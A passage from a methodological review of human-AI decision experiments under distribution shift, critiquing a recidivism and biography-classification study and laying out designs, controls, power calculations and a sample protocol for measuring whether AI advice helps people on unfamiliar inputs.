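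The size of that fall is uncertain. The two groups that practised with explanations and then worked alone showed no significant difference between long and short biographies either, so the human-only group's rise may be partly noise. Liu and colleagues also compared the conditions separately for each kind of input, and those comparisons can't show whether the benefit changed significantly from one kind to the other.

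### Agreeing with predictions that nobody saw

Liu and colleagues measured how often participants gave the same answer as the model, to find out whether people treated it differently on OOD items. Agreement was significantly lower on young defendants in all six conditions in ICPSR and in four of the six in COMPAS. The typical difference was about ten points. They suggest that people "seem to recognize" that the model is more likely to be wrong on OOD items.

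The researchers then separated the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. Participants agreed with wrong predictions significantly less often on OOD items in every ICPSR condition and in three COMPAS conditions. The researchers see this as evidence that people may be better at spotting the model's mistakes on unfamiliar defendants, and as the main reason the gap to the AI shrank in ICPSR.

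The human-only group's agreement with wrong predictions also fell in ICPSR, at the same level of significance, which is a problem for this interpretation. People in that group never saw a prediction, so they could not have recognised that the model was wrong or decided to trust it less. Their result can only mean that unaided people shared fewer of the model's mistakes on young defendants than on older ones.

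A plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that people share fewer of the model's errors on defendants under 25. When a model fits a population well, many of its remaining errors are on people who acted against their record, such as a defendant with a long history of missed court dates who turns up this time. People misjudge those cases too. On defendants under 25, some of the model's errors come instead from weights that do not suit the age group, and people have no reason to make those errors.

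Liu and colleagues report that agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly in each ICPSR group. This doesn't tell us whether it fell more in the assisted groups, who saw the predictions, than in the human-only group. It would have to fall more in the assisted groups to show that people caught more errors on OOD items.

People also shared a surprising number of the model's answers without seeing them. In the human-only group, agreement on in-distribution defendants did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions. If the two rates were equal, at g, then people's accuracy was

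H = gA + (1 − g)(1 − A)

because a person who agrees with the model is right when it is right, and a person who disagrees is right when it is wrong. Putting in the accuracies for ICPSR gives g = 80%, and for COMPAS 82%. Allowing people to agree four points more often with right predictions than with wrong ones, a difference that the test could have missed, lowers both figures to about 75%.

So unaided crowdworkers and a linear model gave the same answer on at least three-quarters of these defendants, presumably because both relied on prior arrests and convictions. In the data that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people who could see the predictions agreed with them on 86% of in-distribution items. Most of that agreement would have occurred without the predictions, even though it looks like deference to a machine. This overlap also helps explain why assistance had so little effect in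 the recidivism tasks, since on most defendants the model gave the same answer people would have given unaided.

On OOD items, most groups in both recidivism tasks agreed with right predictions more often than with wrong ones. Liu and colleagues infer that people "can more accurately detect AI mistakes" on these items. In ICPSR, the difference was significant in three groups, again including the human-only group. People's own knowledge of the cases is enough to produce such a difference.

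The published accounts of this result also conflict for COMPAS. According to the main text, the difference was significant in the human-only group but not in Static/Static or Interactive/Interactive, while according to the appendix caption it was significant in every condition except human-only. Here the average accuracies don't show which account is correct, because either is possible if unaided people agreed with the model on 70% to 75% of young defendants. Basing an argument about COMPAS on this comparison would be unwise until someone recomputes it from the raw answers.

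On BIOS, the pattern was reversed, and people agreed with the model slightly more on short biographies, although the model was less accurate on them. The difference was under four points and significant in only one condition. Liu and colleagues propose that short texts leave people unsure, so they rely on the AI, whereas long texts make them confident enough to overrule it when it is right. This may describe some participants, but the human-only group, which had no AI to rely on or overrule, also matched the model's right answers more often on short biographies. Matching a right answer means being right, and this group was more accurate on short biographies.

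### What showing the predictions did change

People who saw the AI's predictions agreed with the wrong ones more often than people who worked without AI. Unlike raw agreement rates, this difference is evidence of over-reliance. On young ICPSR defendants, it was significant whichever kind of explanation people saw. On short biographies, each of the three assisted groups agreed with wrong predictions more often than each of the three groups without AI. The pattern in COMPAS was similar, though not every pair of groups differed significantly.

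Accuracy did not fall even though over-reliance rose, which suggests that people also followed the model more often when it was right, and that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On the OOD items in ICPSR, the model was right 55% of the time and wrong 45%. If agreement with its wrong predictions rose by ten percentage points, people lost 4.5 points of accuracy. To make up that loss, they had to agree with its right predictions about eight points more often. Even with overall accuracy unchanged, assistance may have changed which defendants people judged correctly.

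In BIOS the gains were larger than the losses, because the model was right on more than three-quarters of even the short biographies. Over-reliance and accuracy both rose, so an oversight policy that aimed only to reduce agreement with wrong predictions could have made these participants less accurate.

### Interactive explanations were popular and did not help

The researchers had hoped that letting people experiment with the model would help them see where it went wrong. Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy over static ones in any of the three tasks, on either kind of input, and did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In ICPSR, the group given interactive explanations throughout agreed with wrong predictions more often than any other group, though not significantly more often than the group given static ones.

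Even so, participants in both recidivism tasks were significantly more likely to call the AI's help useful in the exit survey if they had interactive rather than static explanations during the test. In BIOS there was no significant difference. Liu reports that participants in the interactive conditions also took longer, spending about 12 minutes on the experiment compared with seven for the others.

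Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues watched 15 people from a university use the interface over video calls while thinking aloud. Some hardly touched the controls, and others experimented with them at length. One said of the controls, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." In response, the researchers added a video tutorial and a counter to remind people to use the controls.

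The researchers also suspect that interactive explanations reinforced people's biases. When asked which features had most influenced their decisions, ICPSR participants with interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often than those with static ones, and prior convictions less often. In COMPAS, participants with interactive explanations named race and sex more often. The researchers call this preliminary, and it is weak evidence of bias. Race was one of the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in the COMPAS data, so a participant who learned the model's pattern correctly might also name it. In ICPSR, people who had interactive explanations throughout were wrong more often when they disagreed with the model than people who had them only during practice. This would fit the suspicion, but the difference was not significant.

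### How far the results carry

The main weakness of the OOD figures is how the researchers chose the test items. They first picked the split that hurt the model's accuracy most, then drew the test pool with five random seeds and kept the draw with the largest gap between the model's in-distribution and OOD accuracy. They disclose both steps, and a large gap makes any change in people's behaviour easier to see, but it also makes the shift look more damaging than it was.

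By a rough calculation, perhaps half of the model's drop in accuracy on the chosen pools, which was about ten points, came from the choice of seed. With 180 items of each kind in a recidivism task, chance alone would give the difference in accuracy a standard deviation of about five points. The largest of five independent draws is on average a little more than one standard deviation above the mean, so picking it would add five or six points to the difference. A fresh sample of young defendants would probably have shown the model doing better than 55% or 56%.

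This selection may also have affected the human scores. Liu and colleagues note that the OOD recidivism cases were harder for people and attribute this to the split by age. Since unaided people gave the same answer as the model on most defendants, a pool that happened to be hard for the model would tend to be hard for people too. Comparisons between groups of participants are more reliable because everyone's items came from the same pool.

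The participants were crowdworkers, and a judge or pretrial officer might know things about 19-year-olds that crowdworkers do not. The researchers reply that the workers beat random guessing and were about level with the model on OOD items, so complementary performance was at least possible. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of whether ordinary people can add anything, but it gives little guidance on courts, where H could be higher or people's errors could overlap less with the model's. Using linear models also limits the results, because people may treat a fluent written answer from a large language model quite differently from a label with coloured highlights.

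Two features of the design limit what the comparisons between conditions can explain. First, the human-only group had two practice items while the others had five or six, so comparing it with an assisted group mixes the effect of practice with the effect of the AI. The Static/None and Interactive/None groups are better matched on practice, but their members had already studied the model's reasoning, so they were not fully unaided. Second, every participant who saw a prediction during the test also saw an explanation of it, so the benefit in BIOS and the rise in over-reliance could each have come from the predictions, the highlights or both.

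## How should such an experiment be designed?

A new experiment can avoid several weaknesses of Liu and colleagues' design. The first step is to choose the inputs, because they determine how far the model's performance can fall below people's.

### Four ways to build an OOD test set

| Method | Example | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split on an attribute | Train on defendants aged 25 or over, test on younger ones | One known difference within the same set of records | People may also judge the two groups differently |
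| Hold out a category | Train on cats and dogs, test on foxes | The model's answer is certain to be wrong | Rejecting every answer earns a perfect record |
| Distort images | Add blur or noise to photographs | Researchers control the severity, and the right answer stays the same | People find distorted images harder too |
| Use a new site or later period | Train on one hospital's patients, test on another's | Closest to what happens in use | Many things change at once |

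If the OOD items come from a held-out category, such as the foxes, the test has to include enough cats and dogs that people who reject every AI answer would be noticeably less accurate. Everyone, including the unaided group, also needs a way to answer "neither", and offering that option gives them a hint that some pictures will not fit.

At a new site or in a new period, the mix of cases may change, and so may the relation between features and outcomes, as it did for the Chicago cohorts. This makes the result realistic, so a new site is better for predicting what will happen when a model is used somewhere new. But it also makes the result hard to explain, so an attribute split or a distortion is better for finding out why people fail.

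Whichever method they use, researchers should use one set of records to choose the split, then draw the test items once, at random, from another set. This avoids the exaggerated drop in accuracy in Liu and colleagues' test pools.

### Unfamiliar to the model, or hard for everyone?

Inputs that are unfamiliar to the model may also be harder for people. The unaided baseline partly controls for this, since T − H compares aided and unaided performance on the same items. But difficulty can also change how people use advice. People who are unsure of their own answers may accept any suggestion, so the switch rate could rise on OOD items only because those items are hard. An experiment that compares easy in-distribution items with hard OOD items cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the items being unfamiliar to the model.

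One remedy is to measure difficulty directly. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, did this with an existing dataset in which people named the objects in distorted photographs. It covers 65 combinations of distortion and severity, with four people tested on each. Every combination gets the score

Δ = (mean logit accuracy, distorted − mean logit accuracy, undistorted) / standard deviation, undistorted

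where the logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If people typically scored 90% on clean pictures and 70% on blurred ones, and the standard deviation on clean pictures was 0.6 logits, the blur would score (0.85 − 2.20) / 0.6, or about −2.3. Blur, noise and low contrast then share one scale, which the settings of an image editor cannot provide.

The scores fell into four clusters, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. These names are confusing here, because the scale depends only on people and would be the same for any model. People did no better than chance on pictures in the extreme cluster. Those pictures are of little use in a study of assistance, because people who cannot recognise them have no knowledge with which to correct a model. People's mistakes were also more alike within a level of difficulty than within a type of distortion, which is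 a reason to match items on difficulty as well as type of distortion.

With difficulty measured, researchers can vary it separately from the model's familiarity with the input. For a model trained on photographs, some of them blurred, the four combinations might be:

| | Easy for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model | Clear photograph | Blurred photograph |
| Unfamiliar to the model | Clear drawing | Blurred drawing |

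If people accept bad advice more often on the harder pictures (right-hand column), difficulty is the more likely cause. If they accept it more often on pictures unfamiliar to the model (bottom row), that unfamiliarity matters even when the pictures are equally hard.

Matching items by difficulty using a small pilot is unreliable. When ten people try an item that 70% of people would get right, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Items that look equally hard in the pilot may therefore differ in the experiment, so it has to measure their difficulty again with an unaided group.

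A stronger method relies on an input being OOD only relative to a particular model. Researchers could train one model on defendants aged 25 or over and another on defendants under 25, then show each participant advice from one of the two. A 19-year-old's file would be OOD for the first model and in-distribution for the second. Every file would serve as both kinds of input, so the two kinds could not differ in how hard they are for people. The training sets should be the same size, because otherwise one model may be worse for lack of data.

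### When nobody outside the company knows the training data

This swap requires control over training, which researchers rarely have with large language models. Developers seldom publish what they trained on, so experimenters have to use stand-ins for OOD inputs.

Questions about events after the model's training cut-off are the easiest to find. The facts are new, but the kind of question may be familiar, since next month's football results look much like last month's. The comparison is also invalid if the model can search the web. People who follow the news may already know the answers, which raises H for reasons unrelated to judgement.

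Private tasks, such as a firm's internal files or newly written exam questions, protect against the model having memorised the answers. They are not guaranteed to be out of distribution, since a new contract may resemble thousands of public ones. Items sent to a developer's server may also end up in a later model's training data.

Rare formats, such as a chess position described in prose or a program in an obscure language, come closer to changing the kind of input. But outsiders can only guess that a format is rare in the training data, because developers can generate as many examples of it as they like. People also tend to find odd formats difficult, so human difficulty is again a confound.

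A model can fail on questions it has seen, so low accuracy doesn't show that the questions were unfamiliar to it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave people ChatGPT for questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and acknowledged that the model might have trained on them. They expected their findings to extend to other tasks because the model got only about 68% right, but that score doesn't show whether the questions were OOD.

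A better check pairs each new item with an older one of the same kind that unaided people find equally hard. If the model does worse on the new items, familiarity probably helped it on the old ones. If it does equally well on both, either the new items were not OOD or the model handled them well anyway, and researchers cannot tell which from accuracy. In both cases the report should describe the items by what the researchers know, such as "written after the training cut-off", rather than state that they are OOD.

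### Four groups of people, and the model by itself

The full design has four groups, all tested on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution examples. The first group works alone, the second sees only the model's predictions, the third sees predictions with explanations, and the fourth sees predictions with explanations that contain no useful information. The researchers also score the model by itself on every example.

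| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Prediction only vs people alone | Does seeing the model's answer make people more accurate? |
| Real explanation vs prediction only | Does adding an explanation help further? |
| Uninformative explanation vs prediction only | Do people follow the model more just because some explanation is there? |
| Real vs uninformative explanation | Does the content of the explanation matter? |
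| Any assisted group vs AI alone | Would automating the decision be more accurate? |

The uninformative explanation matters because people may take any explanation as a sign of quality. It should look like the real one and be about as long, but apply equally to every item, as in "The model compared this file with past cases". Highlighting random words is a poor substitute because it draws attention to the wrong parts of the text and could itself harm performance.

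People working unaided should see the same screen as people with AI assistance, but with an empty panel where the prediction would be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for experiments that randomly give people access to AI, calls for such a placeholder so that the effect of a better interface is not mistaken for the effect of better advice. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following its recommendations improves studies, but this one hardly needs testing. Practice should match across groups for the same reason, so every group should see the same number of practice cases and learn the right answers.

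Under the guidelines, researchers should also justify which resources the control group can use. A court officer without the risk tool still has the case file, so the control group should have it too. A programmer without an AI assistant would normally have a search engine and documentation, so taking those away would inflate the measured benefit of assistance.

### Separate groups, crossover, or answering twice

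The cleanest design assigns each person to a single condition, but it needs many participants because people differ in their skill at the task, and those differences average out only in large groups.

In a crossover design, each person works with AI on some items and without it on others, so differences in ability largely cancel. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, used this approach to compare ways of presenting advice. In one of their three experiments, 80 people each judged whether 160 pairs of photographs showed the same man, with two blocks of 40 pairs in each condition. The order of conditions varied between two versions of the experiment, and across the two versions every pair appeared in both conditions.

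This counterbalancing does not remove carry-over when AI changes later unaided work more than unaided work changes later use of AI. In the earlier example, unaided people score 70% on both kinds of input, while assisted people score 79% on in-distribution items and 64% on OOD items. Suppose people who have just used the model keep applying its patterns, so they score 74% on in-distribution items without it and 66% on OOD items. If half the participants start with AI, the measured unaided baselines are 72% and 68%. The measured benefit of AI on in-distribution items then shrinks from 9 points to 7, and the measured harm on OOD items from 6 points to 4. Comparing only the first block of each order prevents this but requires the larger sample that the crossover was meant to avoid.

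Schemmer and colleagues ask for an answer before and after the advice, which measures switching directly, but people may anchor on an answer they have already committed to. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, the program showed its prediction only when it contradicted the participant's first answer. People were less likely to follow this advice than advice shown with the photographs. They rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

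Advice that appears with the case can also anchor people, but on the model's answer instead of their own. An experiment should therefore present the case and the advice in the order the real system will use, and measure unaided performance in a separate group of people. Advice on request needs more careful analysis because people choose when to ask for it. In the face-matching study, participants followed simple match-or-mismatch advice more often when they had asked for it, possibly because they asked about the pairs they were unsure of.

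### What changes after the hundredth recommendation

Most experiments are over before people have had time to get used to the model. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They separate four effects on a given decision:

- The immediate effect compares people seeing the algorithm's advice for the first time with people who have never seen it.
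- The habituation effect compares people who have had advice all along with people seeing it for the first time.
- The global effect compares people who have had advice all along with people who have never had it, and equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it. This is the carry-over that distorts a crossover.

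Suppose the immediate effect on out-of-distribution items is +4 points, because new users check the advice, and the habituation effect after 100 decisions is −7 points, because they stop checking. The global effect is then −3 points. A short experiment would find that assistance helps, even though experienced users would do better without it.

Many trials instead randomize whether the advice is shown on each case, so everyone has had it on about half of their earlier cases. If half the exposure produces half the habituation, assisted decisions are 0.5 points better than those of people who never had the advice (4 − 3.5). If the full skilling effect is −2, unaided decisions are 1 point worse. The difference between assisted and unaided decisions in the trial would then be a benefit of 1.5 points, when the true global effect is −3.

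Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some people always have the algorithm's advice and some never do, while others gain it or lose it at staggered times. At any point in the trial, the researchers can then compare new users, experienced users, people who have lost the advice and people who never had it. The design needs more people than a simple two-group comparison, and the algorithm must stay fixed throughout.

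Both the kind and the number of cases people see beforehand can affect how they handle OOD inputs. A user who has received good advice on 500 ordinary cases may treat the first unusual one differently from a participant whose test items are half OOD. Researchers who care about rare inputs should put a long run of in-distribution cases first, or at least report the mix of in-distribution and OOD cases.

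### Why a published norm is a weak control

Recruiting people to work without AI is expensive, so researchers may want to use a published average for the same test instead. Fernandes and colleagues tried both a recruited group and a published average.

In the first study, 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 LSAT questions and got 12.98 right on average. The researchers compared them with 3,543 people who had averaged 9.45 without AI when another team tested them earlier. The second study recruited its own unaided group, which averaged 9.71, while people with ChatGPT averaged 13.31. The estimated benefit was about three and a half questions in both studies, so the earlier group happened to be a good baseline for accuracy.

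The conclusion about overconfidence changed with the comparison group. People using AI overestimated their scores more than the norm population did, with a bias of 0.45 against 0.23 in a statistical model. The second study, which had a concurrent control group, did not find this extra bias, as the estimates were 0.63 with AI and 0.75 without. Both groups in that study believed they had answered nearly four more questions correctly than they had.

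The second study's smaller sample, to which the researchers attribute the discrepancy, seems unlikely to explain all of it. The 95% intervals for unaided people don't overlap (0.21 to 0.25 in the norm population and 0.58 to 0.95 in the new group), so unaided people in the two samples do seem to differ. The second study promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment and recruited participants from a different place and at a different time. Comparing AI-assisted people with a norm mixes all such differences with the effect of AI, and a new OOD test set will usually have no norm.

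Excluding participants after recruitment can make even a concurrent control group less comparable to the AI group. The second study began with 250 people in each condition and excluded 43 from the unaided group but only five from the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly. If the excluded people had stayed in the analysis and had all guessed among five options, the measured benefit of AI would have been about 4.4 questions instead of 3.6. Researchers should set exclusion rules in advance, report exclusions by group, and show the result with everyone included.

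### Keeping the unaided group unaided

A control group recruited online can open a chatbot in another tab, and people may use AI without meaning to because search engines now include AI-written answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, includes advice on this problem from people who had run such experiments. Some studies try to give the control group the internet as it was in 2023, but parts of today's web are already quite different. Researchers can block certain search engines and sites or supply devices with monitoring software, though participants in longer studies may still use AI at home.

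If the control group secretly uses the tested model on a fifth of the items, the measured benefit on in-distribution items in the worked example falls from 9 points to 7.2, and the measured harm on OOD items falls from 6 points to 4.8. Contamination can therefore make the experiment understate a tool's harm as well as its benefit. If controls use a better chatbot than the one under test, the bias could go in almost any direction.

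The main analysis should still compare people by the group they were assigned to. Dropping controls who used AI breaks the randomisation, because people who cheat may differ from those who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking actual use and adding a second estimate for people who complied. In the example, dividing the 4.8 points by 0.8, the difference between the groups in the share of people who used the model, recovers the 6 points, provided that assignment affects accuracy only through use of the model.

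People in the control group who know that others have AI may get discouraged and work less hard, which exaggerates the benefit of assistance, or work harder to prove themselves, which hides it. To reduce these effects, the consent form can describe the task without telling people what the other condition is, and researchers can offer everyone the tool afterwards. A separate problem is that a growing number of people refuse to work without AI at all, which affects who is left in the control group.

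Bonuses encourage effort but also give people a reason to cheat, as McCaslin and colleagues point out. Kokje and colleagues promised a bonus to the top 10% of performers, which was fair because everyone worked in every condition. If separate groups work with and without AI, the same bonus could leave the unaided group with little chance of winning it. A fixed payment for each right answer, at the same rate in every group, rewards accuracy without making the groups compete.

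Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, researchers should also report who took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited, how long they had, which resources they could use, and what they were paid for. Readers need these details to judge any human baseline.

### People vary, and so do items

Two hundred people who each judge 40 items produce 8,000 answers, but these are not 8,000 independent pieces of evidence. Some people are better than others, and some items are harder. Kokje and colleagues allowed for both by treating participants and face pairs as random effects, meaning as samples from larger populations of people and faces. For an experiment on distribution shift, the basic model is

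logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁ AI + β₂ OOD + β₃ (AI × OOD) + person + item

where AI and OOD are each 0 or 1. The interaction, β₃, shows whether assistance has a different effect on OOD inputs. The effect of AI must also be free to vary from item to item, because a prediction helps on an item the model gets right and hurts on one it gets wrong.

The effect of advice varies widely between items. In the OOD half of the worked example, if every item is equally hard for people, advice raises accuracy by 18 points on each item where the model is right and lowers it by 42 where it is wrong. The average effect is −6 points, with a standard deviation of about 29 points across items. With 20 OOD items, the average effect has a standard error of 6.6 points even if a million people take part. With 800 items, the standard error falls to about 1 point. A study that shows hundreds of people the same few examples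 can measure the effect on those examples precisely, but it gives only a rough estimate of the effect on OOD inputs in general.

Researchers can reduce this error by fixing the number of right and wrong predictions in the test set, then weighting the results to match the model's true accuracy. This is especially useful with accurate models. In the face-matching study, the model was right on 92.5% of pairs, so each block of 40 had only three wrong predictions on which to measure over-reliance. However, adding wrong predictions to the test set may make people more careful than they would be in practice. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment in which people adjusted their reliance to the system's accuracy without being told what it was.

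Results from the logit model also need converting to percentage points, because the same coefficient that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% raises it from 90% to only about 94%. If unaided people find OOD items easier or harder than in-distribution ones, β₃ could be zero even when the benefit in points differs between the two, or nonzero even when the benefit in points is the same.

### Why an interaction needs so many more answers

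Suppose an experiment divides N answers equally among four cells: people with and without AI, on in-distribution and OOD items. To estimate the average benefit of assistance, researchers compare one half of the answers with the other. If a single answer has variance σ², the variance of the estimate is

σ² / (N/2) + σ² / (N/2) = 4σ² / N

The difference between the benefits on the two kinds of input combines four averages, each based on a quarter of the answers:

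4 × σ² / (N/4) = 16σ² / N

The variance of an interaction estimate is four times that of an average benefit estimate, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many answers as detecting an average benefit of the same size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same figure. If the interaction is half as large as the average benefit, detecting it takes 16 times as many answers.

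The table gives the number of answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect when accuracy is around 70%. The last column uses the stricter threshold that the guidelines recommend for new claims about AI.

| Effect to detect | Answers at p < 0.05 | Answers at p < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Average benefit of 5 points | 2,600 | 4,500 |
| Difference in benefit of 5 points | 10,500 | 17,900 |
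| Difference in benefit of 2.5 points | 42,200 | 71,600 |

These figures ignore variation among people and items, so for most designs they are minimums. Having each person answer both kinds of item helps, because stable differences in ability then cancel out of the interaction. Swapping the models, so that the same items are in-distribution for one and OOD for the other, helps more. The unaided baseline is then identical for both conditions, and the interaction reduces to a comparison within the assisted group. The unaided group is still needed to show whether assistance helps or harms.

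### A specimen protocol

Suppose a conservation charity asks volunteers to tell wolves from coyotes in photographs from automatic cameras, and wants to know whether a model would help them with photographs from a reserve it was not trained on. The charity has photographs from a northern and a southern reserve, and biologists have confirmed the species in each one.

1. Register the plan before collecting data. The primary outcome is the benefit of assistance on OOD photographs: the accuracy of people who see predictions only, minus the accuracy of people working alone. The difference from the benefit on in-distribution photographs is the main secondary outcome.
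2. Train one model on each reserve, using the same algorithm, the same number of photographs and equal numbers of wolves and coyotes. Keep both models fixed from then on.
3. Test the models and a few dozen unaided volunteers on spare photographs. Go ahead only if each model does clearly worse than people on the other reserve, because otherwise the experiment has little chance of revealing harm.
4. Draw 400 new test photographs at random from each reserve, half of each species, leaving out any taken within minutes of a training photograph. Run both models on all 800, and do not redraw if the results are disappointing.
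5. Recruit 800 volunteers. Record their experience with AI and their accuracy on ten photographs without help, then randomly assign people with similar scores to four groups of 200. Half of each assisted group sees the northern model's predictions and half sees the southern model's.
6. Give everyone ten practice photographs with the right answers. Assisted volunteers practise on the reserve their model was trained on, with its predictions. Half of the unaided volunteers practise on each reserve, using the same photographs.
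7. Show each person 40 test photographs, 20 from each reserve, in random order and without feedback. Unaided volunteers see an empty panel in place of the prediction. The real explanation outlines the part of the picture that most affected the prediction, and the uninformative one draws the same outline around every photograph's edge.
8. Pay a flat fee plus the same bonus per right answer in every group. Record when people leave the page, and ask at the end whether they used other AI tools, promising that the answer will not affect their pay.
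9. Analyse everyone as assigned, with people and photographs as random effects, and convert the results to percentage points. Report H, A and T for both kinds of input, along with the switch rates when the model was right and when it was wrong.

Each group gives ten answers per photograph. In an assisted group, about five come from people advised by the model trained on that reserve and about five from people advised by the other model. If the standard deviation of people's accuracies is about six points, and photographs vary as in the worked example, the standard error of the primary outcome is roughly 1.5 points. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a harm of about 5.5 points at the stricter threshold.

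## Do people notice when an input is unlike the training data, and do warnings help?

Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment saw nothing on the screen to indicate that a defendant was younger than anyone in the training data. Many users of real systems also get no warning, so they have to guess from the case itself, or from their past experience with the model, that a prediction may be unreliable.

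### A case that feels hard can make people lean on the model more

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied reliance on a model under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, and found that people relied on the model more when inputs were out-of-distribution. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to participants thinking their own performance was worse on those inputs.

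Whether that was a mistake depends on how well people would have done alone. Suppose their unaided accuracy falls from 75% to 55% on the new inputs, while the model's falls from 85% to 70%. The model's lead grows from 10 points to 15, so relying on it more is sensible. But in the worked example from earlier sections, unaided people are right on 70% of both kinds of input, and the model drops to 60% on the OOD ones. If people wrongly feel that those inputs are harder for them, and the switch rate rises from 60% to 80% as a result, the harm from assistance grows from 6 points to 8.

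Other experiments that Zhang, Buchner and colleagues review also suggest that the feeling of difficulty matters. In one, people relied more on a decision aid when a task felt difficult, whatever its objective complexity. In another, people thought a model was less accurate when it made mistakes on easy items than when it made them on difficult ones. People will probably notice when a model calls a fox a cat, but they may lose little trust in one that misreads an ambiguous X-ray. In a third experiment, however, participants looked at the AI's recommendations for longer on difficult items but did not agree with them more.

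### Using one's own opinion to check the model

People who get no feedback on a model's accuracy can still compare its answers with their own. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked crowdworkers to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. On each of 30 items, participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer. The first 20 were items that people in a pilot study had answered confidently, with at least 80% giving the same answer. The model matched that majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these items, depending on the participant's group. The last ten items measured how much participants relied on the model. Participants never learned whether any answer was right.

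People followed the model more on the last ten items when its answers had matched theirs more often on the first 20. But some of the majority answers were wrong, so the model that always matched people's answers also matched the wrong ones they were confident about.

Agreement is a blunt instrument even when the two sides' errors are independent. In a two-choice task, a person and a model then agree with probability

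P(agree) = HA + (1 − H)(1 − A)

so each point of accuracy that the model loses lowers agreement by only 2H − 1 points. For someone who is right 70% of the time, that is 0.4 points. When the model's accuracy falls from 85% to 60%, as in the worked example, agreement falls from 64% to 54%. Over 20 items, this means two extra disagreements, which is no more than the usual chance variation in a set that size. Someone who is right 95% of the time would see agreement drop by 22.5 points, so it makes sense to look at the items one feels sure about, provided that one is usually right to feel sure.

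Checking a model's answer against one's own can fail completely when the person and the model make the same errors. In Liu and colleagues' ICPSR task, unaided people gave the model's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong, at least on older defendants, so their agreement with the model was no evidence that it was right. Lu and Yin warn that people may over-rely on models that share their biases and under-rely on models that could have corrected those biases.

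In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people the model's accuracy on the first 20 items, which was either 50% or 80%. Reliance then depended mostly on that figure, and the model's agreement with people's own answers no longer mattered. Under distribution shift, an accuracy figure from familiar inputs might lead people to dismiss disagreements that would have alerted them to a problem with new ones. The experiments did not test this, because all the items came from the same set of speed-dating events. Participants' first answers measure unaided performance on each item, but no separate group worked without the model.

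A third experiment varied how confident people felt when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed. Confident disagreements reduced reliance on the model if people had mostly agreed with it on items they felt sure about, but made no difference if they had mostly agreed on items they felt unsure about.

In all three experiments, people carried a belief about the model from one set of items to the next. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju use the term *choice independence* for judging an AI separately on each task (*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*). People can do that only if they know the task has changed. The change is obvious when they go from speed dating to bail, but not when they go from a 26-year-old defendant to a 19-year-old.

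### Similar corrections for typical and unusual cases

People may also know that a model needs correcting but correct it by the wrong amount. *Warnings and Endorsements* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks in which people adjust an algorithm's numerical prediction. It calls inputs that are representative of the training data *inliers* and unrepresentative inputs, or OOD examples, *outliers*. People should ideally adjust predictions more for outliers, where the algorithm extrapolates. The researchers expected people to make adjustments that were too similar for inliers and outliers, which they called "naïve adjusting".

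Suppose an algorithm predicts a café's daily iced coffee sales from the temperature, and it was trained on days between 10 and 25 degrees. The owner knows that the predictions run low and adds 20 to each.

| Day | Algorithm's prediction | Best possible prediction | Owner's prediction | Algorithm's miss | Owner's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees (inlier) | 100 | 105 | 120 | 5 | 15 |
| 35 degrees (outlier) | 160 | 200 | 180 | 40 | 20 |

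The owner halves the error on the hot day but triples it on the ordinary one. If one day in ten is hot, the owner misses by 15.5 coffees on average, while the algorithm alone would miss by 8.5. So people who fail to notice outliers can also increase the error on typical inputs, by applying a correction to them that only the outliers needed.

In the first experiment, people who faced a mixture of inliers and outliers were about 2.4 to 2.8 times as far from the optimal prediction (143% to 176% further) as people who faced only one kind. People who faced only one kind could settle on a single adjustment, large for outliers or small for inliers. Those who faced a mixture did worse because they had to tell the two apart, as people normally must when unusual cases arrive among ordinary ones.

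The second experiment tested warnings shown when an input's feature values were outliers, endorsements shown when they were inliers, and the two together. On average, warnings reduced the deviation from the optimal prediction by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and both together by 49%. These are large effects for a simple message, but if people in this experiment started out as far off as those in the first, both messages together would still have left them 24% to 41% further from the optimum than people who faced only one kind of input.

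A third experiment added "fringeliers", inputs whose features lie just outside the training range. A warning about such an input may prompt a large correction where the algorithm's prediction needs only a small one, but the researchers report that the messages still helped.

All of these percentages compare people who saw the algorithm's predictions with other people who saw them, not with people who predicted without AI, so they don't show whether the algorithm helped or harmed people on outliers. If the café owner could have guessed hot-day sales to within ten coffees unaided, cutting the 20-coffee miss by 49% would only make the owner about as accurate as they would have been without the algorithm.

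### Showing how unfamiliar an input is

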